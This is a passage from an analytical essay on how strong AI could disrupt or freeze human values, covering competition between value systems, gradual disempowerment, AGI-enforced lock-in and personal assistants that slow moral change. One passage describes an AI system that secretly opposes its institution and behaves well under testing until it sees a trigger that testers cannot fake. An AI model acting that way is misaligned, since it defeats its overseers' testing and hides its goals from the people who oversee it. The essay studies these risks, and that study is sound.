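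Shulman imagines two civilisations that start spreading through space at about the same time. One only wants to expand, while the other wants to create happy lives but waits until its probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can. The second civilisation's probes have to carry instructions for what to do then, but they already carry enormous amounts of data for navigation and construction. He estimates that the extra instructions might slow them by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

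A growth advantage of one part in a trillion per generation would take about 14 trillion generations to turn a thousand-to-one minority into a thousand-to-one majority. Even with daily copying, that is 38 billion years, nearly three times the present age of the universe. Shulman adds that the number of galaxies within reach is limited. Without that limit, even this tiny difference in speed would eventually decide who controlled nearly everything.

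Hanson accepted that this could work for agents with a lot of foresight and self-control. It also needs a time when they can safely stop competing. If a rival can attack at any moment, the first civilisation to turn its factories over to making people happy may lose those factories. Assadi treats the reply as a case of his third barrier because it works only if defence eventually becomes strong enough.

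Christiano argues more generally that evolution favours patience. Suppose two investors start with equal sums, but one spends more of her returns, so her fund grows by 3% a year while the other's grows by 5%. After 200 years, the second fund is about 47 times as large. If people can also choose successors who share their values, those who care most about the distant future should end up with most of the influence over it. Christiano expects these people to have fairly altruistic values, so he is hopeful about the result.

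But selection for patience is still selection on values. Maria could copy the winning strategy by working every Sunday for thirty years and saving the money, but her father would be dead before she spent it on him. People who want to see their children grow up or enjoy this summer with friends can't postpone those things either. Christiano accepts that preferences about one's own life would eventually lose nearly all their influence. His argument covers only values that can be satisfied later, which excludes many of the things people care about most.

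Patient people also differ from one another. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that religious and political fanatics can care about the distant future as much as altruists do. He models this with the replicator equation, a standard tool for studying selection:

rate of change of a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

In one of his examples, patient altruists start at 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and have a growth rate of 1.8. Everyone else cares mainly about the near future and has a growth rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls because the fanatics have become common enough to raise the average growth rate above 1.5.

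Crawford doesn't claim that this will happen, and he thinks it implausible that either group would keep the higher growth rate forever. Altruists may be better at cooperating and at working out what is true, which would give them influence out of proportion to their numbers, while fanatics may be quicker to seize power and silence dissenters. He concludes that we have no good way to predict which of these advantages will matter more, so we should not be confident that patience will lead to a good future.

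### The cost of checking successors

An agent that copies the winning strategy must also make sure that its successors still have its values when the time comes to act on them. One essayist on LessWrong argues that this could be a lasting disadvantage, because the agent has to test each new design and may have to reject a powerful one that it doesn't understand, while an agent that is happy for any successor to have power can use the new design at once without testing it.

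The essayist compares this to countries that sent out colonies whose loyalty they could not guarantee. Many colonies broke away, but some became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's culture. Today's most powerful societies are also not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. These comparisons are loose, since strict societies may be weak for other reasons, such as corruption or a lack of trade.

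Suppose careful minds devote 1% of their growth in each generation to checking their successors, while careless minds do no checking and 1% of their successors end up with different values each generation. A careless line that starts out outnumbered a thousand to one will outnumber the careful line a thousand to one after 1,390 generations, but fewer than one in a million of its members will still have its original values (0.99 to the 1,390th power). The careful minds will have kept their values but lost nearly all their power to minds with many new values, which now compete with each other.

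So carelessness wins in this example only because checking uses so many resources. If checking used one part in a million of an agent's resources instead of 1%, the same change would take almost 14 million generations, or about 38,000 years of daily copying. A commenter on the essay expected the share to be at least that small, because a civilisation that uses the energy of whole stars would barely notice some extra computing but could lose everything to a successor that turned against it. The commenter also thought that the hard part was working out how to pass on values at all, and that agents would have to do that work only once.

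The essayist replied that checking minds might get harder as the minds became more capable. A superintelligence could easily check a mind like a human's, but it might find another superintelligence as hard to check as humans find today's AI systems. Even if checking eventually became easy, a long period of competition, at least as measured in generations, could come first and determine which values were left to preserve.

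The commenter's argument seems stronger for the distant future, and the essayist's for the period when AI systems first start designing their successors. At that stage, companies and governments would be racing one another using methods of checking that nobody fully trusts, and a lead of a few months might matter a great deal. The essayist gives continued competition at least a 30% chance. If that is right, Shulman and Christiano have shown only that competition need not change values.

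### Institutions that stop needing people

Companies, governments and cultures compete, just as individuals do, and so far they have all needed people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this need is a large part of why they serve human interests, and that AI could remove it without any AI system trying to take power.

Suppose the mayor of Maria's city wants to cancel the Sunday bus. At the moment she has reasons to keep it, because the city needs its residents, and people who can't get around work less, pay less tax and may move away. If AI systems did nearly all the work, and the companies that ran them paid nearly all the tax, cancelling the bus would cost the city very little. A mayor who spent the money on power lines for data centres might attract more companies than one who kept the bus. Maria would still care about her father, but fewer and fewer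 institutions would have a reason to take that into account.

Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that get most of their income from oil, where rulers often take less notice of citizens because they don't depend on citizens' taxes. They also think the problems would reinforce each other, because companies that needed fewer workers would have more money for lobbying, and governments that depended less on voters would have less reason to resist it.

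The argument about culture bears most directly on values. Until now, people have had to create songs, stories and moral ideas, and others have had to like them enough to pass them on. An idea that ruined its followers' lives could still spread, but it would tend to lose followers. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, chose who saw it and discussed it with one another, ideas could spread because they suited those systems or the companies running them. Children who spent much of their time with AI companions could then grow up with values selected in this way.

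The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that things could go this badly if developers learned to make each AI system do what its user wanted, at little extra cost. People could then ask very capable AI advisers whether they were losing control and what to do about it, and they could tell the AI systems they owned to look after their interests. People who owned shares in the companies could have influence without a job.

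Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the users would still be competing. A director's AI adviser might warn that replacing the last human managers would be bad for society. The director might agree but replace them anyway because a rival was about to. Good advisers could help with this ordinary coordination problem but would not necessarily solve it. Ownership would also protect only people who owned something, and only while governments enforced their property rights.

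The evidence from oil is mixed as well. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work in any rich country, yet governments spend heavily on them, because they can vote and other people care about their parents. So institutions can go on serving people whose work they don't need. But Norway still depends on its workers, and pensioners live among voters who expect to become pensioners themselves. No country has yet had to keep its promises to its citizens while needing hardly any of them.

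## Strong optimisers that hold values fixed

An optimiser strong enough to change human values might also be strong enough to preserve them. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays dominant for a very long time and is very hard to change. Religions and empires have tried something like this, but they had to rely on human followers, who forget, disagree and die.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; later edition from Forethought, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI could hold values fixed. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Even if such AI were not superintelligent, it could be far better than people at preserving values, because its owners could copy it, test it thousands of times and restart it from a saved state.

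Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to store detailed values without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursue those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. These claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone would build such an institution.

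### Why earlier regimes did not last

AGI might remove some of the reasons that governments have fallen or changed course. One is foreign intervention, which a world government would not face. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, until Germany lost the war. Japan had almost completely given up guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Another is death, since a new ruler may want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have kept power for only four more years if nobody aged. Ending ageing might do more to keep the values of whole populations stable, since it would slow generational replacement.

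New technology has also favoured new values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology. It might matter little even before then, if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

Finally, coups succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside. An army of AI systems that shared the government's goals would do neither.

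Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this list is complete. They use it to argue that the short lives of past regimes are weak evidence about regimes run by AGI. The argument that strong optimisers could disrupt values relied on the same reasoning.

### Copying values without errors

Writing preserves values poorly. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of someone whose values are being preserved or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with that person.

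Digital storage can also correct its own errors. Suppose a computer stores one bit, a 1, and there is a 1% chance each year that it flips to 0. If the computer keeps three copies and resets any odd one out to match the other two every year, it loses the bit only when at least two copies flip in the same year:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Three copies therefore cut the yearly risk from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, and five copies cut it to about 1 in 100,000.

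Real hardware is much more reliable than this. One estimate for ordinary computer memory is about 1.5 errors a day per 100 billion bits. The table applies that rate to a mind of 10¹⁵ bits (an illustrative figure) that is checked every day for a billion years.

| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit on a given day | Wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about half, which is pure noise |
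| 3 | 6.8 × 10⁻²² | about 250,000 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻³² | about 0.00001 |

Each additional pair of copies makes a lost bit about 20 billion times rarer. More efficient codes give similar protection with less storage. Engineers can also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles the number of machines needed for each one.

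All of this assumes that errors affect each copy independently. A meteor that hits the building destroys every copy in it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world. Spreading them out would not fix a mistake in the original, because the system would preserve the mistake as faithfully as the rest.

### Applying old values to new situations

A perfect record of someone's values does not determine how to apply them in a changed world. Suppose Maria's city sets up an institution to make sure no parent is left to eat alone. Five hundred years later, one father exists as three emulations running at different speeds. The stored mind has to learn what an emulation is before it can decide which of them his daughter should visit.

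Learning could change a mind's values. If AI designers could keep a system's goals separate from everything else it knows, the system could learn freely while its goals stayed the same. But humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AGI may do the same.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could start several copies and give each one the facts in a different order. If the order changed the verdict, something would be wrong. The institution could also describe a well-informed copy's plan to a less-informed one. If the less-informed copy was sure that the plan broke a rule it never wanted broken, the well-informed copy had probably drifted.

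Voting removes most random mistakes. If each of nine judges has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.09%. But if all nine hear an argument that misleads any judge who hears it, they will all be wrong.

Tests could also miss an AI system that secretly opposed the institution, because it could behave well until it saw something its testers could not have faked, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Inspectors might catch it by reading its internal calculations, if they had learned to interpret them.

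As a last resort, a cautious institution could avoid any question that makes its systems disagree. It could stop people from doing philosophy, or halt technological progress so that new situations rarely arose. Incoherent values could then remain stable indefinitely without anyone endorsing them on reflection, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this is the least certain part of the argument. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, and the researchers cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it doesn't encounter aliens.

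### Keeping control

A natural disaster could still remove an institution with stable goals from power. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At a constant rate, the risk over a million years would be 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰). But asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and machines that ran on nuclear power could keep working without sunlight.

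Human opponents would be harder to ignore. In principle, the institution could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person constantly. It would probably need much less surveillance, as long as it could stop others from building powerful weapons or leaving for space to start a rival civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cyberattacks, since a highly centralised world might have weaknesses that a divided one would not.

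This part of the argument assumes an institution that already has unchallenged power, so it does not show that one would win the competition described in the last section. Rivals might create such an institution by agreement, if they could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. They could also make it stable for only a few decades at first, then extend that period as they grew surer of what they wanted. Dictators who want lasting influence, for example, would have a motive to try, as would groups that want a permanent ban on certain weapons. But Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could not later change.

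### Tomasik's doubts

Brian Tomasik's essay on goal preservation, published on Reducing Suffering, gives several reasons to doubt that goals will be easy to lock in. An agent that cares about outcomes has a strong incentive to protect its goals, but it may not be able to.

A future civilisation may have no single place where its goals are stored, which would make them harder to hold fixed. An economy, for example, has no central list of goals, and its behaviour results from millions of people and companies pursuing different aims. If AGI takes the form of many interacting systems, the goals of the whole will shift as systems join and leave, even if each system keeps its own goals.

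Software's goals are also much easier to edit than human values, which shared genes have protected from drift. Tomasik therefore expects AGI to speed up drift unless people work hard to prevent it.

Self-improvement makes it harder to keep values fixed. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI system that makes a billion changes to itself is bound to go wrong if it cannot prove them safe. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk from each one would have to be about 1 in 10 billion. Such proofs may not be possible for systems that learn from data in ways nobody fully understands. Asking a human to approve each major step may not help either, since she would understand very little of what she was approving.

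An institution could respond by refusing to improve its AI systems, which Finnveden and colleagues think would be the easiest way to achieve stability. It could do this safely only after its rivals were gone, so Tomasik's point applies most strongly to the period before any lock-in.

He thinks values could change so much in that period that the ones civilisation finally fixes would seem almost completely alien to us. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago noticing that tails were getting longer and concluding that animals in the distant future would have long tails. Recent growth in human compassion may be an equally poor guide to future values. He also argues that it would be surprising if, out of all the life in Earth's history, people in this century were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

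This last argument is weaker than it looks. If AGI first makes lock-in feasible, the people who first build it have an opportunity that no earlier mammal had, and they are not a random sample of all life. They could still fail to use that opportunity, or leave the decision to successors who no longer share their values.

### Whose values would last

Finnveden and colleagues' definition of global value lock-in covers only the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might end up with any of a wide range of values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower range, and this is very unlikely to change.

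Suppose the institution in Maria's city still works after 500 years, but people no longer mind if a father eats alone. Daughters visit because the institution makes them, much as they pay their taxes. The founders' value still determines what happens. But if human values are things people care about for their own sake, this one has become a machine's goal that originated with humans. The case would be less clear if emulations of the founders were still running, because a few people who cared would still exist.

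An institution with a loyal AI army could leave its citizens' beliefs alone, since the citizens could not threaten it. Their values might then drift as far as they would have without the institution, while the citizens lost the power to act on them. To keep citizens caring about their parents, the institution would have to shape their upbringing, edit their desires or control what they heard. It would then be a strong optimiser acting on human values to keep them as they were in the past.

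These aims can conflict even in a well-meaning institution. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that wants to stay in power, obey a certain population and not interfere with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of the three.

### Fixing everything or fixing a few things

An institution could lock in only a few constraints, such as basic human rights or a ban on certain weapons, and leave everything else open. Or it could protect a procedure, so that values could change through voting or moral reflection but not through a coup. Finnveden and colleagues think this kind of limited stability might be good, and that some of it may be needed to prevent someone else from locking in bad values for ever.

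In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, rather than for one fixed vision of the future. Viatopia is a state from which society can steer itself towards a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that future is. A society in this state would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions.

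An institution that holds fewer values fixed preserves fewer of its founders' errors. But even a short list of constraints written in 1700 could have included the right to own slaves, and someone would still need to interpret the list.

Procedures contain value judgements too. If every emulation has a vote, whoever makes the most copies wins. A vote also cannot prevent the slow changes that Dearnaley describes, since a majority would approve each one. Fixing a procedure therefore protects people's control over their values more than it protects the values themselves.

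### Assistants that keep people as they were

AI could also slow changes in values without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) explores this possibility with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour, then influences the user towards the values it has learned.

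The model represents values as points in a space with 60 dimensions. Each user has a position V, and the assistant has an estimate of that position, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions, and it moves as society changes. In outline, the equations for each step are:

change in V = w × (E − V) + α × (M − V) + pull towards neighbours + small random changes

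change in M = λ × (V − M)

Here w is how quickly people learn from experience, and λ (lambda) is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of the user. Tomašev and colleagues call α (alpha) "alignment strength", but in practice it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that estimate.

If E moves at a steady speed v, users end up following it at a fixed distance:

lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

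The table uses the model's default settings for w (0.05) and v (0.002).

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

A strong pull towards the assistant's record of users' values is dangerous when that record is old. If the assistant learns quickly, the pull does little harm, because it draws users towards values they held a moment ago.

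Even in the worst row, values change as fast as society does, but with a delay. Norms would freeze only if the assistant stopped updating altogether. With λ at zero and α at 0.4, the equations imply that users would make only a ninth of any change that new conditions called for, and would get no further.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden shock. Users with weak assistants (α = 0.1) recovered, while those with strong ones (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted until the run ended 120 steps later. The researchers also prove that the effects of any shock eventually fade if all the rates are above zero, so "trapped" is too strong a word for these users. At the default rates, users with strong assistants would still have about 37% of the gap to close after 120 steps, and those with weak ones about 6%.

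Users would have little reason to abandon an assistant that was holding them back. In the model, they judge it by how well it matches their own values, not by how well those values suit the world. At the default settings, the match is so close that they use the assistant 99.8% of the time.

The effect is larger if society follows what people value. If institutions adapt to public opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, society without assistants would change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. It would change at a third of that speed with the default assistants, and at a sixth with α at 0.4.

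Companies may also train assistants to follow a fixed set of principles. In the model, these principles pull everyone towards the same point. If two separate communities have their best values at +1 and −1, and their assistants give neutral principles as much weight as the user, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5 at the default rates.

The proposed remedy is for assistants to pull less and learn faster whenever their users have fallen behind. That requires knowing where E is, which a real assistant could only guess. Tomašev and colleagues add that rapid adjustment might make values swing back and forth.

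The model's rates are assumptions rather than measurements, so it shows how a freeze could happen but not how likely one is. Its population is also fixed, so young people never replace old ones. Users in the model move towards whatever serves them best, which describes social norms better than it describes what people care about for its own sake, as Maria cares about her father, whom she would not stop loving just because it became inconvenient.

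*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that when language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write, this loop will entrench existing values and reduce their diversity. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the long-run effects of such loops as unknown. These effects may be weaker if people use varied or personalised systems, or distrust the advice they get.

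The DeepMind model also assumes that people ought to follow every change in E. If a society were sliding into persecution, the persecutors' values might be the ones that served people best, and an assistant that held its users to their old values would be protecting those users. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their equations cannot distinguish this case from harmful lock-in.

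## What would count as the default outcome

Whether such an assistant protects people or holds them back depends on how their values would have developed without it. Anyone who says something disrupted human values is comparing what happened with some other course of events, and people who disagree about disruption often make different comparisons.

### Five baselines

Suppose 80% of adults in Maria's city now care a great deal about spending time with their parents, and that in a hundred years only 30% will. The table compares that outcome with five baselines, using illustrative figures.

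| Baseline | What it assumes | Share who would care | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | People go on caring about what they care about now | 80% | 50 |
| Ordinary drift | Values change as they would if nobody built strong optimisers | 65% | 35 |
| Unaimed optimisers | Strong optimisers exist, but nobody uses them to change values | 55% | 25 |
| Present incentives | Strong optimisers exist, and companies and governments use them as it suits them | 30% | 0 |
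| Reflection | People have the values they would endorse after careful thought | 70% | 40 |

The outcome in the city is the same in every row, yet the shortfall ranges from 50 points to nothing.

Ordinary drift is the right baseline for asking whether strong optimisers cause disruption, because it removes them and leaves everything else in place. Someone drafting a law needs the present-incentives baseline, because the law's value is the difference it makes to what would otherwise happen. That baseline doesn't show whether an outcome is good, though. Lung disease may be the default outcome for a heavy smoker, but it is still bad for him.

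Reflection is a standard for judging futures rather than a forecast, and by that standard even a perfectly stable future can look like a disaster. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) guesses that if a correct moral theory exists, a future that follows a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. He guesses that a future like the present, in which nobody optimises for any moral view, would have less than a tenth of the value of that compromise. On these guesses, the world could lose over 99% of the possible value even if human values stayed exactly as they are.

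Some of the baselines are also hard to pin down. A world without strong optimisers might still have gene editing, so ordinary drift could be much larger than anything in the survey data. The baseline "nobody aims them at values" cannot describe how developers treat the AI systems themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an AI system has no natural default values that its makers could leave alone, so they have to train it towards something, even if carelessly.

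### The same scenarios against each baseline

The next table gives a verdict on whether each scenario's effect would be a disruption if the scenario happened and the effect were large and lasting.

| Scenario | Present values | Ordinary drift | Unaimed optimisers | Present incentives | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion aimed at values | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it pays | Usually |
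| Systems rewarded for people's responses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Often |
| Chosen changes to human nature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if people want them | Disputed |
| Competition between value systems | Yes | Mainly in speed | No | No | Probably |
| Deliberate preservation | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | If it preserves mistakes |

Two people can therefore agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about how much of it is disruption. Someone who compares the future with today will see disruption almost everywhere, but hardly any of it will count as disruption to someone who compares the future with where present incentives lead.

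An institution that held everyone to today's values would disrupt nothing if the default is for present values to continue, but it would be disruptive if the default includes the moral change that people could otherwise expect.

Changes that people choose are disputed because people might approve of every step and the first generation might still reject the result. Dearnaley's estimate of roughly 50% for such an outcome depends on judging it by the values of the people at the start. Competition mostly changes the speed of selection, which already acts on human populations, but copying digital minds could compress thousands of years of selection into a few. Assadi's lower bound concerns futures that almost nobody would have chosen. If that bound is high, present incentives are likely to lead to something people would reject on reflection, even though they couldn't count as disruptive if the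 default were defined as whatever they lead to.

### Hanson's case that large drift is normal

Hanson, whose forecasts about emulations came up earlier, thinks that most fear of AI is fear of the future in general. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, an essay he published in 2023, rests on three premises:

- Culture can shape people in very different ways.
- Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at a pace that roughly tracked technology and the economy.
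- That pace will rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so.

He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, whether or not they are AI systems, and that some of us will live to see it. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived 80 years would see 4,000 years' worth of change.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying in a debate that the economy's doubling time has fallen from about a quarter of a million years, 20,000 years ago, to 1,000 years a few centuries ago and 15 years now. Another fifty-fold rise in the growth rate would bring the doubling time below four months.

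Probably only machines that did most human work could make the economy grow that fast. If so, this rapid change belongs to the unaimed-optimisers baseline, not to ordinary drift. Hanson's argument would then show that AI could transform values simply by speeding up the economy, but not that values would change as much without AI.

Some people reply to Hanson that speed is what makes AI different. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is not convinced, and asks why clock time should matter when we could count the events that the main actors live through. A year may be a long time to a digital mind, but humans would still experience it as a year, and a city would still need months to debate a law. Clock time stops mattering only if we have already decided that humans are no longer the main actors.

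*Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview, covers Hanson's more recent view that humanity has broken the process by which cultures used to improve, and that the resulting drift threatens civilisation. But he also fears efforts to prevent change. In Lantz's account, he expects people who dislike strange futures to coordinate against them, as many countries did against nuclear power, so that humanity never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

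### Whether AI widens the range of values

The main reply to Hanson is that biology has limited past drift in human values, and that AI systems need not have those limits. In one debate that Lantz paraphrases, Grace suggested that instrumental values change a lot while core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, change little. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be.

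Hanson also doubted that anyone can say which values are the core ones. Someone who loves a particular song may not mind if people forget it, as long as they still like hip hop. She may not mind losing hip hop if they still like music, or losing music if they still enjoy something difficult and expressive. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that people don't need one, because whatever they value, at whatever level, gives them a reason to preserve it.

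Garfinkel agrees with Grace about biology. He thinks it gives people at least a very strong bias towards certain values, and that an AI system need not share this bias, so AI is a natural thing to worry about. Hanson expects AI systems to inherit many human values, because people will build them to fill human jobs and please human customers. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith says Hanson doesn't argue enough for this. A system that fits into the human economy may behave well without sharing human values, and the laws that now restrain it may stop restraining it once AI systems hold most of the power.

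How fast values change and how far they move are separate problems, as the random walk from the discussion of chosen changes shows. Fifty times as many steps would take values about seven times as far from the start if nothing pulled them back, but no further than before with a 2% pull. So if human biology supplies a pull, faster change brings values to the edge of their usual range sooner but takes them little further. If editing or AI removes the pull, faster change also takes values much further from the start.

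### Would the ancient Greeks object to us?

Hanson often points to how much values have already changed. Lantz reports him saying that people from the ancient world would be upset that we don't worship their gods, honour our family lines or defer to our elders, and that we are more promiscuous and self-indulgent. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who debated Hanson, thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and, after reflection, approve of most of our values. He added that he would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC.

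Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be after reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone had explained why he was wrong. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Carlsmith then accepts Hanson's factual claims for the sake of argument. He argues that if ordinary drift would eventually produce people whose world we would find worthless even if we fully understood it, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it, however normal such drift is.

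Hanson replies that we are glad the Greeks did not try to fill the future with people like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that whatever produced them did not produce somebody with different values, and that would include beings who wanted as much suffering as possible. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they left us alone. This is awkward for Hanson, who holds both that they would be horrified by us and that we should copy their restraint.

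This seems right but incomplete. A large change can be both normal and bad, just as infant mortality was for most of history. But Carlsmith admits that trying to control future people's values still makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem.

### Whether humanity was ever in control

That discomfort has less force if, as Garfinkel argues, no generation has ever really chosen the future, and none will while competition is strong or values drift at random. He suggests replacing the fear of "losing control" with one of three clearer worries:

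- Even the most powerful people may come to have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world.
- Humanity may miss a rare chance to take control for the first time, by coordinating and making some decisions permanent.

He illustrates the difference between the first and the last with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulation. Those people may have at least as much influence over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives.

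All three worries could come true even if AI systems do as their users intend. Garfinkel notes that the United States' 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear weapons failed because of politics, not because of how the bombs were designed.

One participant in the exchange replied that humanity can lose the potential for control without ever having had control. Another suggested that AI will settle the future either way, so this chance at control may also be the last. The second reply depends on lock-in happening, but Forethought argues only that lock-in is feasible.

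Taking control would also harm some people. Carlsmith's essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943) discusses Lewis's fear that one generation would master human nature and then decide the values of every later one. "Humanity" would then control its future only in the sense that a few early people had taken control from everyone else.

### What aligning the first AI systems would achieve

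The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that fear of misaligned AI is a fear of value drift, and that aligning the first generation of very capable systems would not end it. Those systems would build successors, and he sees no reason to assume that values would stay fixed in every later generation.

A critic compared this to telling a ten-year-old who is about to be hit by a car that she will have different values in twenty years anyway. Barnett answered that the analogy should use a ninety-year-old. Being hit by a car would still be bad for her, but she would lose a few years rather than a lifetime.

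Her age corresponds to the rate of drift, so we can put rough numbers on the disagreement. Say that a world run by aligned systems is worth 1 point per generation by present values, that a misaligned system would make it worth 0, and that the world lasts 10,000 generations. Without drift, aligning the first systems gains 10,000 points. If each generation preserves 99% of what the one before it preserved, the total gain is:

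1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points

So in this example, someone who assumes that values will stay stable overstates the stakes a hundredfold. But the first aligned systems might help people find a way to stop harmful drift. If they had a 10% chance of succeeding completely, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090 points. Most of that gain would come from the chance of stopping drift, which a misaligned first generation would eliminate.

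The critic also objected to grouping cultural change with a takeover that kills everyone. Barnett replied that drift could include equally drastic shifts. That may be so, but people alive today have reasons to avoid being killed that don't depend on what happens in a thousand generations. They can also foresee and influence the next few decades far better than the distant future.

### What a change costs

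A baseline shows how far values have moved, but not whether the move matters. Armstrong proposed a measure of distance that can help judge this, in the comments on his essay *Values determined by “stopping” properties*. The distance from one set of values, U, to another, V, is how much worse the world would be, by U's standards, if it were optimised for V instead of U.

Let U stand for Maria's values, measured as the number of hours of pleasant, real company her father has each day. V is the same measure, except that it also includes fake company.

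| Option | Score by U | Score by V |
|---|---|---|
| A recording he takes for a phone call | 0 | 1 |
| A real phone call | 1 | 1 |
| A visit by bus | 4 | 4 |
| A home next door to Maria's | 10 | 10 |
| A perfect simulation of Maria, day and night | 0 | 16 |

At present only the first three options exist. The visit ranks highest under both sets of values, so the distance from U to V is 4 − 4 = 0. A strong optimiser makes the last two options possible. Someone with Maria's values would then choose the home next door, but an optimiser working for V would choose the simulation, so the distance becomes 10 − 0 = 10. The new options alone cause this increase, since U and V are as alike as before.

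A commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that the result depends on how hard things are to supply. If real company were as easy to supply as the simulation, the difference between U and V would matter much less.

Armstrong notes that the measure is not symmetrical. By V's standards, leaving matters to U would lose 16 − 10 = 6. The measure also breaks the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. This is unsettling because a series of small changes in values can add up to a large loss, as happened to Gandhi with his pills. For example, Maria's generation might rate three possible worlds at 10, 9 and 0. Her children's generation prefers the second, at 10, and rates the third at 9. Her grandchildren's generation likes the third best. Moving from Maria's values to her children's loses 1 by Maria's standards, and moving from her children's values to her grandchildren's loses 1 by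 her children's standards. But moving from Maria's values to her grandchildren's loses 10 by Maria's standards.

A small difference between U and V may do little harm even when there are many more options. If scores by U and V follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, the option that V ranks highest will on average be 90% as good by U's standards as U's favourite, whether there are a thousand options or a million. The loss rises only from about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations between those two cases. It was much larger in Maria's case because the two sets of values agreed about ordinary options but disagreed completely about one that only a strong optimiser could provide.

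### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky thinks human values are generally like this. His "fragility of value" thesis is that human value has several dimensions, some of them so important that losing any one would make the future worthless. A future without boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. A future without concern for reality might put everyone in a simulation, and one without consciousness might be full of busy machines that feel nothing.

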